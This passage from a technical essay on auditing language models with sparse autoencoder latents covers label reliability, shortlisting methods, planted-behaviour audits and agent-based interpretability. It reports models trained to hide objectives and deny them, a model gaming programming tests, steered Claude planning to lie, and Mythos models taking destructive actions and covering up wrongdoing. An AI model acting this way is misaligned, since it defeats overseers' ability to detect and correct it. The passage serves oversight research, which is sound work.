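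Latent 11 shows a different fault in the test. The expert's label, which said the latent anticipates a next word related to applications, scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. To use the expert's label, Haiku would have to infer what Gemma was about to predict, which isn't part of the detection task.

An earlier comparison also suggests that the experts' extra detail is to blame rather than a lack of skill. When one of EleutherAI's researchers labelled 35 GPT-2 latents by hand, his labels were similar to the language models'. The SPAR experts investigated further and had to account for weak activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the strong ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026) also found signs of this difference in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They showed Llama five snippets that activate the same latent,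 four from the strongest tenth of its activations and one from the weakest. Llama picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When strong and weak activations differ that much, a short label for the strong ones is easier to apply than an accurate label for both.

The embedding scores are almost equal for all three methods, so the experts' labels were about the right subject. They scored lower when a language model had to apply the label to each snippet. I expect both explanations to hold for some latents, and the "so far" case shows that the scoring model accounts for at least part of the gap. We could measure that part by having people who hadn't seen the latents predict the activations from both sets of labels.

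Some latents may have no short description at all. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the 27 latents by how much of their activation comes from one token. The best label averaged 91.6% for latents where a single token accounts for at least half of the activation and 76.7% for those where no token accounts for a tenth, though each group has only five latents. They take this as weak evidence that the dictionary limits the scores more than the labelling method does.

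The agent had a steering tool for finding latents that are about the output, but seldom used it because labels were chosen by score and what it learned from steering didn't raise the scores. On latent 7, it tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times for a gain of about two points. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, or $390,000 to $1.7 million for a million latents.

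A preference for simple labels is dangerous in a safety audit. A pipeline that keeps the better-scoring label may choose "Requests for medical advice" over "Requests for medical advice from someone who pretends to be a doctor to get a drug" because the first is easier to apply, and so discard the detail an auditor needs.

### A random sample from a larger dictionary

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, checked a larger dictionary and got a much worse result. They drew 200 latents at random from the 262,000 in a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B and read the texts that activate each one most strongly. They saw no coherent pattern for 155 of the latents. The Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 of the other 45. This means 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 17%.

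Later in the same paper, the researchers collected training data by having a language model filter the labels, keeping those that were specific and fitted at least seven of eight snippets. This left at least 48,000 usable labels for a dictionary at layer 16. For layer 31 it left fewer than 24,000 after they had set aside 2,200 for testing, which is less than 10% of the dictionary and roughly agrees with the 11.5% from reading by hand. The filter seems to work, since the 50 surviving labels they inspected were generally consistent with their texts. Reliable labels also clustered among the low-numbered latents, which this kind of SAE learns to favour, so checking only the first 50 latents of such a dictionary would make its labels look more reliable than they are.

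The study by Paulo and Belrose suggests the opposite. People took an intruder test like the one in the protein study, in which they picked the odd snippet out of five. Across 105 latents they were right 64% of the time, and only one latent in seven scored below 30%. But these latents came from a model with only 135 million parameters, and finding the odd snippet is easier than saying what the other four share. Paulo and Belrose argue that a latent can be interpretable even if nobody can sum it up in a sentence. If so, some of the 155 latents may represent something real that a label can't express.

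The failure rate therefore depends heavily on the dictionary and on the standard used to judge the labels. The 38% from one small dictionary and the 88.5% from another can't be applied to Claude's, so an auditor needs to estimate the rate from a random sample of the dictionary being audited.

Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 to describe a latent from its direction alone, without using any texts. They add the direction to the model's activations while it completes the sentence "The target concept is:". After training on 48,000 filtered labels, the best version agreed with the existing label for 52% to 56% of randomly drawn latents that had passed the filter, compared with 1% to 2% before training. The judge was lenient and counted a broader or narrower concept as agreement. Agreement also doesn't prove that either label is right, and the method may copy mistakes from the labels it was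 trained on. It could still serve as a second opinion that takes little compute, and latents where the labels disagree could be examined more closely.

### Labels and what a latent causes

Most labels describe the texts that activate a latent, but an auditor usually wants to know what the latent makes the model do. EleutherAI found a latent in a Pythia model that is active on various function words and punctuation, and Llama found no pattern in the texts. When Llama was also given the tokens that the latent makes more likely, such as "her", "she" and "herself", it revised its description to include them. An auditor can add such tokens to every label with almost no extra compute, since they come directly from the logit weights.

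Paulo and colleagues report a similar latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, and its label had a detection score of only 0.6. They wrote a separate set of labels based on what happens when a latent is forced to be active, and gave these labels intervention scores. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some latents that look meaningless from the texts that activate them have an effect that is easy to describe. Intervention scores were higher for real latents than for latents of an untrained SAE or for randomly assigned labels.

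Huang and colleagues (2023) found that the usual scores for neuron labels do not accurately measure how well a label predicts the effect of intervening on the neuron.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gap in whole dictionaries in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs, each with 16,000 latents, across three language models. For each SAE, they scored the labels of 1,000 latents with a detection test and steered the model with 100 of these latents. A language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between the average label score and the average steering score was 0.30, which means that in a randomly chosen pair of dictionaries, the one with the higher average label score also steered better about 65% of the time.

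The correlation was stronger in the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54, and disappeared in those with hundreds of active latents per token. When the researchers kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which steer best, the correlation was about zero. The study compares dictionaries, so its results don't show how well an individual latent with a good label will steer. But they also don't support using label scores to choose which latents to suppress in a safety measure.

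### Labels such as "deception"

The labels that matter most in a safety audit are the hardest to check with these scores. Suppose a latent labelled "deception" has a detection score of 95%. The test snippets come from web text, where deception mostly appears in novels, news reports and advice columns, and none of them contain a case in which the model itself deceives someone. The score therefore can't show whether the latent is related to knowing about lies or to telling them, a distinction that Templeton and colleagues drew.

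Short snippets also make some latents hard to label. "I checked the figures twice and they are correct" is a lie if the speaker never checked them, but the 32 tokens around the sentence may not show whether the speaker did. A latent that tracked the model's own lying could be active on some sentences like this and inactive on others, with no pattern that the labelling model could see. It might get a vague label and a poor score, while a latent for the vocabulary of betrayal gets the label "deception" and a good score.

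A proper test would use the same sentence in two tasks, one where the model has checked the figures and one where it hasn't. In both, the model produces or reads a sentence claiming it has. If the label is right, the latent should be active only when the claim is false. If it is active on all of 30 such lies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of lies of this kind that it misses. If it is equally active on the honest versions, it responds to the wording. Ma and colleagues' candidate reasoning latents often failed in this way, because a few typical words were enough to activate them.

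The auditor has to test sensitivity separately. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "harmful request" latent that is active on only some harmful requests. Studying the latent would show how the model handles those requests, but its label would not indicate that it misses others.

### What the labels are good for

The best-supported use of the labels is searching a dictionary. A search for "biological weapons" among a million labels returns a short list in seconds, and a wrong label on the list wastes only the time it takes to read the texts that activate that latent. With little extra work, the search can also cover the tokens each latent promotes and several labels per latent, including longer ones that score badly.

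A label is also a reasonable first guess for a deep dive. Reading examples and writing a description takes half an hour of the central ten-hour estimate, so a good label saves at most 5% of the work. It can add more work than it saves if the researcher looks only for evidence that fits it. The counterexample tests in a deep dive guard against that.

Label scores can help set priorities. A latent that scores low on every test needs another method, perhaps one that looks at its effect on the model's output. A high score doesn't show how often the latent misses its concept, what it causes, or whether it would be active in the model's own behavior. A dictionary's average score is also a weak guide to how well its latents steer the model.

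A search of the labels can't show that a dictionary has no dangerous latents. Suppose it has one, and the search misses it exactly when its label fails. The search would then miss it 38% of the time at the failure rate from the SPAR study, and 88.5% of the time at the rate from Meng and colleagues' sample. Having several latents for the same danger would improve the odds of finding one, but only if their labels fail independently. Labels for one concept probably fail for the same reason, so a pipeline that can't describe one latent about the model's own lying is unlikely to describe another.

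## Choosing the safety-relevant latents for deep dives

An auditor can choose latents for a deep dive by searching their labels, or by starting from prompts, a latent's effect on the output, a comparison of the model before and after training, or steering. Each method shortlists different latents, so the choice of method partly determines what the audit can find.

The shortlist may have to be limited to a few dozen latents. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a 24-hour alignment review before the company's own staff could use an early version widely. In that time, fifty people working eight hours each could complete 40 ten-hour deep dives.

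### Starting from prompts

Templeton and colleagues had too many latents to inspect one by one, so they mostly searched with prompts. They ran Claude 3 Sonnet on a text about a concept and listed the latents most active on one of its tokens, using automated labels to read the lists quickly. For example, the top five latents on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

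The latents most active on a prompt about a concept often respond to punctuation or syntax instead of the concept. To remove these, the researchers kept only latents that were active on several prompts about the concept and dropped any that were also active on a similar prompt without it. For example, they asked Claude questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and dropped the latents that also responded to a question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for robots, consciousness, entrapment, ghosts, and AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity.

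Checking which latents are active on a prompt can reveal some that nobody would have thought to search for. When the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed that it had, though its architecture doesn't allow this. Just before the answer, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active, which a search of the labels for "lying" would have missed. When the researchers held this latent at twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

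The searches also found latents for unsafe code, backdoors, bias, flattery, manipulation and secrecy. With the unsafe-code latent set to five times its maximum, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security hole. With the secrecy latent set to the same multiple of its own maximum, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

Templeton and colleagues nevertheless write that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". For instance, they could not tell what the latent for threatening AI was doing when Claude answered a question about its feelings. They suggest that Claude might use it to explain that it is trained to be harmless. A latent's place on the shortlist is therefore a reason to do a deep dive, but only weak evidence that the latent is dangerous.

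Searching with prompts finds only latents that are active on the chosen texts. If a model misbehaves only in response to an unusual trigger, and no prompt includes that trigger, the latent behind the behaviour will not be on the list.

### Ranking latents by their effect on the output

A latent that matters to an answer may rank low by activation. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it completes with "Sacramento". They ablated the active latents to see which made that answer more likely than "Albany". Latents for the Los Angeles Lakers, California and Los Angeles were among the five with the largest effects, but they ranked 70th, 97th and 162nd by activation. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects.

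Ablating every active latent separately takes a lot of compute, but a gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. The gradient g has one entry for each entry of the activation x and measures how much the output changes when that entry changes slightly. The contribution of latent i is then approximately

f_i(x) × (d_i · g)

and ablating the latent should lower the output by this amount. In the toy example from the first section, latent 2 had activation 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), while latent 5 had activation 2 and direction (0, 0, 1). If g = (0.1, −0.05, 0.3), latent 2 contributes 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 and latent 5 contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The less active latent matters six times as much. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, eight of the ten latents that ranked highest by this estimate were in the top ten by ablation, although Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

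Guo and colleagues explain why scores computed only from activations and answers can't replace the gradient. Suppose two latents are always active together and only one of them affects the answer. Both have the same correlation with the answer, so ordinary text can't show which one to steer. The choice of tokens also matters, because a linear probe that reads only the last token of a prompt gives no weight to latents that are active only earlier. In three of the four language models they tested, about a third of the latents selected for a task had a real effect according to the gradient but almost no effect according to such a probe.

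Guo and colleagues then checked which ranking put the most influential latent first. In 28 comparisons, they steered the candidate latents at the scale of their highest observed activations and noted which one changed the answer most. The gradient had ranked that latent first in 16 comparisons, an importance score based on activations in three, and the probe's coefficient in one. The gradient did much better than the other two, but it still put the wrong latent first in 12 comparisons. Guo and colleagues designed this test after seeing their main results, and they used tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers.

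An auditor using gradients has to choose an output to measure. To study a refusal, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude how to make methamphetamine and ranked latents by their contribution to the word "cannot" in its answer. The top latent responds to texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Deception is harder to study this way because no single word in an answer shows that the model is deceiving the user.

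Gradients also predict the effect of steering well only when the change is modest. Guo and colleagues found that when they steered at five times a latent's maximum activation, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. Templeton and colleagues often steered at five or ten times the maximum. A latent can therefore rank low by gradient and still produce alarming text when steered that far, and an auditor then has to ask whether the model would ever reach such an activation on its own.

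### Comparing a model before and after training

If a model starts to behave badly after some training, the latents that changed during that training are good candidates for a deep dive. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this approach to study how training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. When they trained GPT-4o on wrong car maintenance advice and asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

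"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" describes a search through a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o. The researchers ran the original model and versions that had become misaligned after retraining on 44 prompts that tend to bring out such behaviour. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose from the original model to the retrained ones, then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. A language model graded the answers for malicious or illegal content. For the most promising latents, the researchers raised the steering strength as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%, and ten latents stood out.

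| Stage | Latents left | Time for ten-hour deep dives on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 2.1 million | 11,700 person-years |
| Largest rise in activation after training | 1,000 | 5.6 person-years |
| Strongest effect on misalignment when steered | 10 | 100 hours |

The strongest of the ten is a "toxic persona" latent that responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering with it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and steering against it made the retrained models behave better. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

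The ten latents on the final list ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by their rise in activation. The nine that rose most are not on the list, so the rise alone is a poor guide to what causes the behaviour. The choice of cutoff also matters, since a cutoff of 100 would have kept only four of the ten, although those four include the strongest.

Labels would have been a poor substitute for the steering stage. The latent ranked 401st is labeled "misc. fiction/narration", and the one ranked 573rd is about first-person narrative. An auditor looking for labels about harm would have skipped both. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a later study of the same problem, relies more on labels. It takes the 200 latents that rise most and the 200 that fall most in each training domain. It then selects among them by hand, giving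 priority to latents whose explanations mention jailbreaks, harmful content, deception or mockery, and to latents that appear in the rankings for several domains. Including the falling latents is useful because training can also make a model dangerous by weakening latents for refusal or safety guidance.

Wang and colleagues also ran the comparison using only the texts they had trained the models on, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were among the top 100. This matters for an auditor who doesn't yet know what the bad behaviour is. But the steering stage still needs a behaviour to measure, and Wang and colleagues don't know how well it would work without one.

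The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but showed more deception in other tests. The second result is more convincing because that model was not used in the ranking that identified the latent.

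Wang and colleagues describe their case as a relatively easy audit. They knew the behaviour in advance, could trigger it easily and could grade it automatically. The training between the two models was brief and narrow, so the misaligned latents were likely to be among those that changed most. After months of broad training, thousands of harmless latents might have changed as much. Comparing the two models also can't find a latent that was already just as active in the original, for example because the dangerous behaviour came from pretraining.

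### Steering with every latent

For a known behaviour, an auditor could skip the ranking and steer with every latent. With 44 prompts and one answer per prompt, a dictionary of 2.1 million latents requires about 92 million answers. At 200 tokens per answer and the $5 per million tokens used in the earlier labelling estimate, they would cost about $92,000, plus a smaller amount for grading. The same money would pay a researcher for only 92 deep dives at $100 an hour. The commercial price is only a rough guide because steering requires access to the model's internals, but the calculation suggests that the ranking stage saves more compute than researcher time.

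Steering with every latent would catch those that the ranking drops, but each screen tests for only one behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' study, the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while one of the sarcasm latents made it give more false answers. A screen for illegal advice could have missed the sarcasm latent. Steering with single latents also misses behaviour that needs two or more of them, and this dictionary has 2.2 trillion pairs to test.

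A steering screen can also raise false alarms, which the ablation step of the deep dive should help to expose.

### Whether a shortlist helps the auditor

Researchers can test a shortlist by planting a problem in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward signal and conceal that it was doing so, and three found the hidden objective. With only four teams, a 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 30% to 95%. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because teams that know the answer can't take part again.

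In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, or scepticism about AI regulation. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all learned not to admit to it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in each set of runs it had one additional tool. It ended each run by making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

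To build its shortlist, the SAE tool runs the model on 50 general questions and takes the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model then removes latents whose labels describe syntax and other low-level patterns, and drops every token where the remaining labels don't share a theme. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the cutoff for this last filter using a subset of the models, because the unfiltered lists were too long and noisy for the agent.

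With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The SAE tool helped little on any type of model. Each of the three most successful tools has a second language model write many varied inputs and returns only the audited model's responses, with no information about its internals. One lets the audited model continue raw text without the chat format (58.0%), one has it write the user's messages (53.2%), and one forces its answers to start with certain words (51.6%).

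The SAE tool did help with one behaviour. Some of the models trained on documents were sceptical about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The tool listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Runs out of 16 that found the scepticism about regulation |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
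| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words | 14 |
| Forced opening words, with many varied inputs | 15 |
| Raw text completion, with many varied inputs | 15 |

For another model, which cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code, the tool listed latents for the formats of competitive programming problems. The agent didn't work out what they meant and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Somebody still has to turn a shortlist into a hypothesis, and a human expert might do this better than Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that Sheshadri and colleagues used.

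These results are evidence against one way of building a shortlist more than against SAEs in general. The tool ranks latents by activation, which the Kobe Bryant example and the work by Guo and colleagues show is a weak guide to their effects. It also doesn't compare the model with the original Llama, though such comparisons can help. In a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, an agent that compared activations before and after training identified the training domain significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The SAE was also trained on the original Llama, so it might have no latent for a concept that arose only when the researchers planted the behaviour.

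Still, an auditor with little time should probably start with the methods that need no SAE, since they found more and would save the hours that deep dives take. Internal methods may be more valuable when a model conceals its behaviour well. But in this benchmark, on the models trained more thoroughly against confession, tools that read or change activations did worse on average than chat alone, by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

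### Latents in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on the testing of a new model. Both Anthropic cards discussed here include analyses of model internals, and much of that work begins with behaviour the company had already seen. The card for Mythos Preview has sections on overly aggressive actions and on two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. It examines the internal representations behind destructive actions, including "transgressive action" features, and how later training affected them.

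According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a version from after the initial training, and then used gradients to find the latents that mattered causally. The labels listed in the summary include "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". This method is close to what Guo and colleagues recommend, and the output to measure is the model's behavior in the incident.

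Starting from incidents keeps the shortlist small, because only latents active in a particular transcript are candidates. This method can explain a known problem, but it won't find one that hasn't yet shown up in behaviour. Anthropic also monitored activations across large numbers of transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. That extends the search beyond known incidents, but only for the monitored concepts.

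Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a newer model released in June 2026, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. According to the company's interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Behavioural tests alone could hardly support this claim, since a model may not mention what it has recognised.

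The claim needs the same kind of paired test as a "deception" label. If the evidence is that a latent for wrongdoing was active while the model deleted somebody's files, an auditor should check whether the latent is also active when the user has asked for the deletion.

### False alarms and missed latents

All these methods flag some latents that don't matter for safety and miss some that do. Suppose 100 latents in a dictionary of a million matter. A search finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which is about 1,000 latents. The shortlist then has 1,080 latents, of which 80 (7%) matter. Ten-hour deep dives on all of them would take 10,800 hours, or about six person-years, and would not cover the 20 latents that the search missed.

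As with the label scores, there are so many harmless latents that false positives outnumber correct flags, here by more than twelve to one. The amount of work therefore depends largely on the share of harmless latents that the search wrongly flags.

| Harmless latents wrongly flagged | Length of shortlist | Share that matter | Deep dives on the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,080 | 0.8% | 56 person-years |
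| 0.1% | 1,080 | 7% | 6 person-years |
| 0.01% | 180 | 44% | 1 person-year |

If only ten latents mattered and the search caught eight of them, the list would be nearly as long, and fewer than one in a hundred latents on it would matter. Reviewers who examine dozens of harmless latents in a row may start to expect the next one to be harmless. Mixing in a few latents known to be dangerous would help show whether reviewers still notice them.

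A second check of one hour on each of the 1,080 latents takes 0.6 person-years. If it keeps nine in ten of the safety-relevant latents and rejects nine in ten of the others, 72 safety-relevant latents and 100 others remain. Deep dives on these 172 take just under one more person-year. The total falls from six person-years to about 1.6, but the team misses 28 safety-relevant latents instead of 20.

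The missed latents are harder to deal with because nobody knows how many there are. If there were 20, random deep dives on the unflagged latents would need about 139,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting even one. It takes less work to estimate the total by running two different searches and measuring their overlap, as ecologists do when they mark and recapture animals. If one search finds 80 real latents, the other finds 60 and 48 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100.

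This works only if the searches miss different latents. Suppose both easily find latents with clear labels and strong activations, and the overlap is 58. Together they have found 82 latents, and the formula gives a total of about 83. The team would conclude that it had missed one latent when it had missed 18. Two searches are less likely to miss the same latents if they start from different evidence, such as a comparison of two models and a steering screen, than if both depend on labels.

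### Whether finding problems is enough

Some of the disagreement about SAE audits is about their purpose. On one view, an audit only has to find problems. Red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its faults) and ordinary tests can't prove a model safe either, but developers still find them useful. Wang and colleagues' latent showed signs of trouble before their behavioural test did, which could prompt a developer to check the training data. The problem was also easy to fix, since a few hundred good examples removed most of the misbehaviour.

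The opposing view is that audits matter most when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, and at that point a search usually finds nothing alarming. If the audit can support only positive findings, that result is no reason to release the model. In practice, people will treat it as one anyway, concluding that nothing alarming is there without checking whether the search could support that claim. Templeton and colleagues hope for an affirmative safety case, which needs stronger evidence than a list of finds.

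Supporters of search can reply that a clean result is evidence even if it isn't proof, and that its weight depends on how often the search finds problems that exist. In AuditBench, averaged over all the tools, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having such a behaviour, and an audit with no false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to about 5% if such audits catch half of these behaviours, but only to 8% if they catch 22%.

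Critics can answer that nobody knows which rate applies to a real model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they planted their behaviours with narrow training, which may make the behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. A search also does worst on dangers that nobody has imagined, and planted tests have the same limitation because researchers have to think of a behaviour before they can plant it. More broadly, Anthropic warns in its card for Mythos Preview that its current alignment methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems.

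Even deep dives on every latent wouldn't prove that something is absent from the model, because they would miss concepts that have no latent and everything in the reconstruction error. An auditor who requires such proof has to reject SAEs altogether, even for uses in which they have already found something.

It seems reasonable to accept the first view when a finding leads directly to action, as in debugging a model, investigating an incident or monitoring training. When a clean result is used to argue for release, the critics are right that the auditor needs to state a detection rate and how it was measured. This requires less than proving that the model has no problems, and a developer can do it by planting varied problems in copies of its own model and recording how many the same search finds.

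Much then depends on whether latents that respond to descriptions of a danger also respond when the model itself does the dangerous thing. Templeton and colleagues hope that an SAE trained on text that discusses a danger in the abstract will also detect concrete instances of it. Their latent for security vulnerabilities responds to both discussions of vulnerabilities and vulnerable code, and many of their latents respond to images even though they trained the SAE only on text. They call these observations very preliminary, however, and vulnerable code is easier to recognise than a model lying about its own work.

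## Handing the deep dive to AI agents

Someone still has to do the deep dives on the shortlisted latents. Since 2025, several groups have tried giving this work to AI agents, language models that choose their own next step and can run experiments on the audited model. An agent can write new texts, measure whether the latent activates on them, and revise its guess if the results contradict it, whereas a one-shot label is a guess from examples that a program picked.

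### How the agents work

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits the job into four roles, all played by GPT-5. The first role reads the ten texts that activate a latent most and proposes several explanations. The second writes a test sentence for each explanation, and a program measures the latent's activation on it. The third compares the result with the explanation's prediction. The fourth accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or asks for another test sentence. The agent can accept more than one explanation, which suits a latent that responds to several things.

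One latent in Qwen3-4B had a one-shot label about English contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and concluded that it responds only to "can't". Random test snippets rarely reveal that a label is too broad in this way.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-shot labels on ten latents from each of four layers in each of three models. A language model wrote new sentences from each explanation, and a sentence succeeded if it pushed the latent above half its highest known activation. Averaged over the 12 layers, 59% of the sentences succeeded for SAGE and 30% for the one-shot labels. The gain was smaller in another test, where the explanations were used to predict activations on unseen texts: the average correlation was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for the one-shot labels. SAGE's extra experiments therefore helped more with triggering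 a latent than with predicting its activation.

The choice of test sentences matters a lot. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent. The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built took a similar approach to a latent that responds to recorded evidence. It wrote sentences about music videos and found that the word "video" was not enough to activate it. *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, a 2026 workshop paper, raises the possibility that some latents seem uninterpretable only because researchers stop after one guess.

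Some reported gains from refining labels are weaker than they look. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which tests each label on 24 sentences, ranks the candidates on seven scores and revises up to four times. A refined label beat the one-shot label for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But four rounds produce four refined labels to compete with one original, so a refined label would win 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the original won for 16.7% of latents and the four refined versions for between 16.7% and 23.3% each, which is close to an even split.

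Individual cases are better evidence for InterpAgent. One latent had a one-shot label about knowledge and understanding in technology, which missed that the activating texts were in informal French. All four refined labels mention this.

### What DAFI tries to explain

*From Input to Output* introduced Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation (DAFI) in September 2026. DAFI comes closer to a deep dive because it investigates what activates a latent separately from what the latent causes. For each latent, it writes an input hypothesis, an output hypothesis and a functional hypothesis about how the two are linked. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 2B responds to text about tourism, and amplifying it makes names such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia more likely. The functional hypothesis is that the latent moves the model from tourism to particular destinations.

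Each hypothesis has its own test. For the input hypothesis, a language model writes sentences that should activate the latent and closely related ones that should not. The hypothesis passes if at least 80% of each kind behave as predicted. The published input score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which stays low if either is low. Percentages of 90% and 60% give a score of 72%.

For the output, DAFI amplifies the latent in texts where it is already active. It then lists up to 30 tokens whose logits (the raw scores behind the model's probabilities) rise most and up to 30 whose logits fall most. A language model marks the tokens that fit the output hypothesis, and the score is

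(rise on matching tokens − fall on matching tokens) / total rise

with a pass mark of 0.5. Suppose "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 1.5. The hypothesis "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and scores 0.83. The vaguer "adjectives" also covers "fierce" and scores (5 − 1.5) / 6 = 0.58, which is lower but still a pass. The researchers added the subtraction because an earlier version of the score rewarded hypotheses broad enough to cover everything.

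A language model scores the link from 1 to 5. The pass mark is 4, which requires a clear relation supported by evidence from both the input and the output.

DAFI has up to ten rounds to improve its hypotheses and reworks only the part that failed. If closely related sentences activate the latent, it adds exclusions to the input hypothesis and writes harder sentences. If the output hypothesis misses promoted tokens, it can look at more tokens or try other prompts. It also stores successful repairs as written "skills" to use on later latents.

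### How well DAFI did

The researchers tried DAFI on 250 latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 16,000 latents. Of the first guesses, 20 (8%) passed all three tests, and 200 (80%) passed after refinement, which took 2.92 rounds on average. The pass rate is sensitive to the pass marks. With an input mark of 90%, about half of the latents pass, and with a required link score of 5, 16% do.

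The researchers compared DAFI with three other methods, including Token Change and Claude Code. Token Change describes a latent in one step from the tokens that become more likely when researchers amplify it. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the same tools and pass marks as DAFI.

| Method | Latents | Input score | Output score | Link score (1–5) | Million tokens per latent |
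|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | | | 0.796 |
| Token Change | 100 | | 27.8% | | 0.005 |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.08 |
| Claude Code, unlimited | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 0.758 |

The limited Claude Code could not start another round once it had used as many tokens as DAFI, but it always finished its first round, which used many tokens. It passed all three tests on 2 of the 25 latents, while the unlimited version passed them on 19.

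The comparison uses DAFI's own tests, which favours DAFI. Its lead over SAGE comes mostly from closely related sentences that should not activate the latent. DAFI got 91.2% of these right and SAGE 72.8%, but DAFI revises its hypotheses until they do well on this test. Claude Code had the same targets, so comparing it with DAFI is fairer. But it ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model DAFI also used, so its result is weak evidence of what a coding agent could do with a Claude model.

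Of the 250 latents, 215 passed both the input and the output test, and for 70.7% of these the two hypotheses described different concepts. Most of the differences were easy to explain, as with tourism and destinations. But for 7% of the 215, the evidence didn't establish any link between the concepts. One of these latents responds to "progress" and promotes British usage such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

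DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged hypotheses it had written and revised itself, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge the output and link hypotheses again, using the same evidence but without seeing the original scores. The two models agreed on whether a hypothesis passed for 87.1% of output hypotheses and 80.4% of link hypotheses. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, since two judges that each passed 80% of hypotheses at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

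Two of the paper's authors also rated how plausible the link hypotheses were for 40 latents, chosen to cover all five layers and a range of scores. Neither saw DAFI's scores or the other's ratings. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with DAFI's link scores, and fell on the same side of the pass mark as DAFI's for 38 and 37 of the 40 latents. The 95% interval for an agreement rate of 38 out of 40 is about 84% to 99%.

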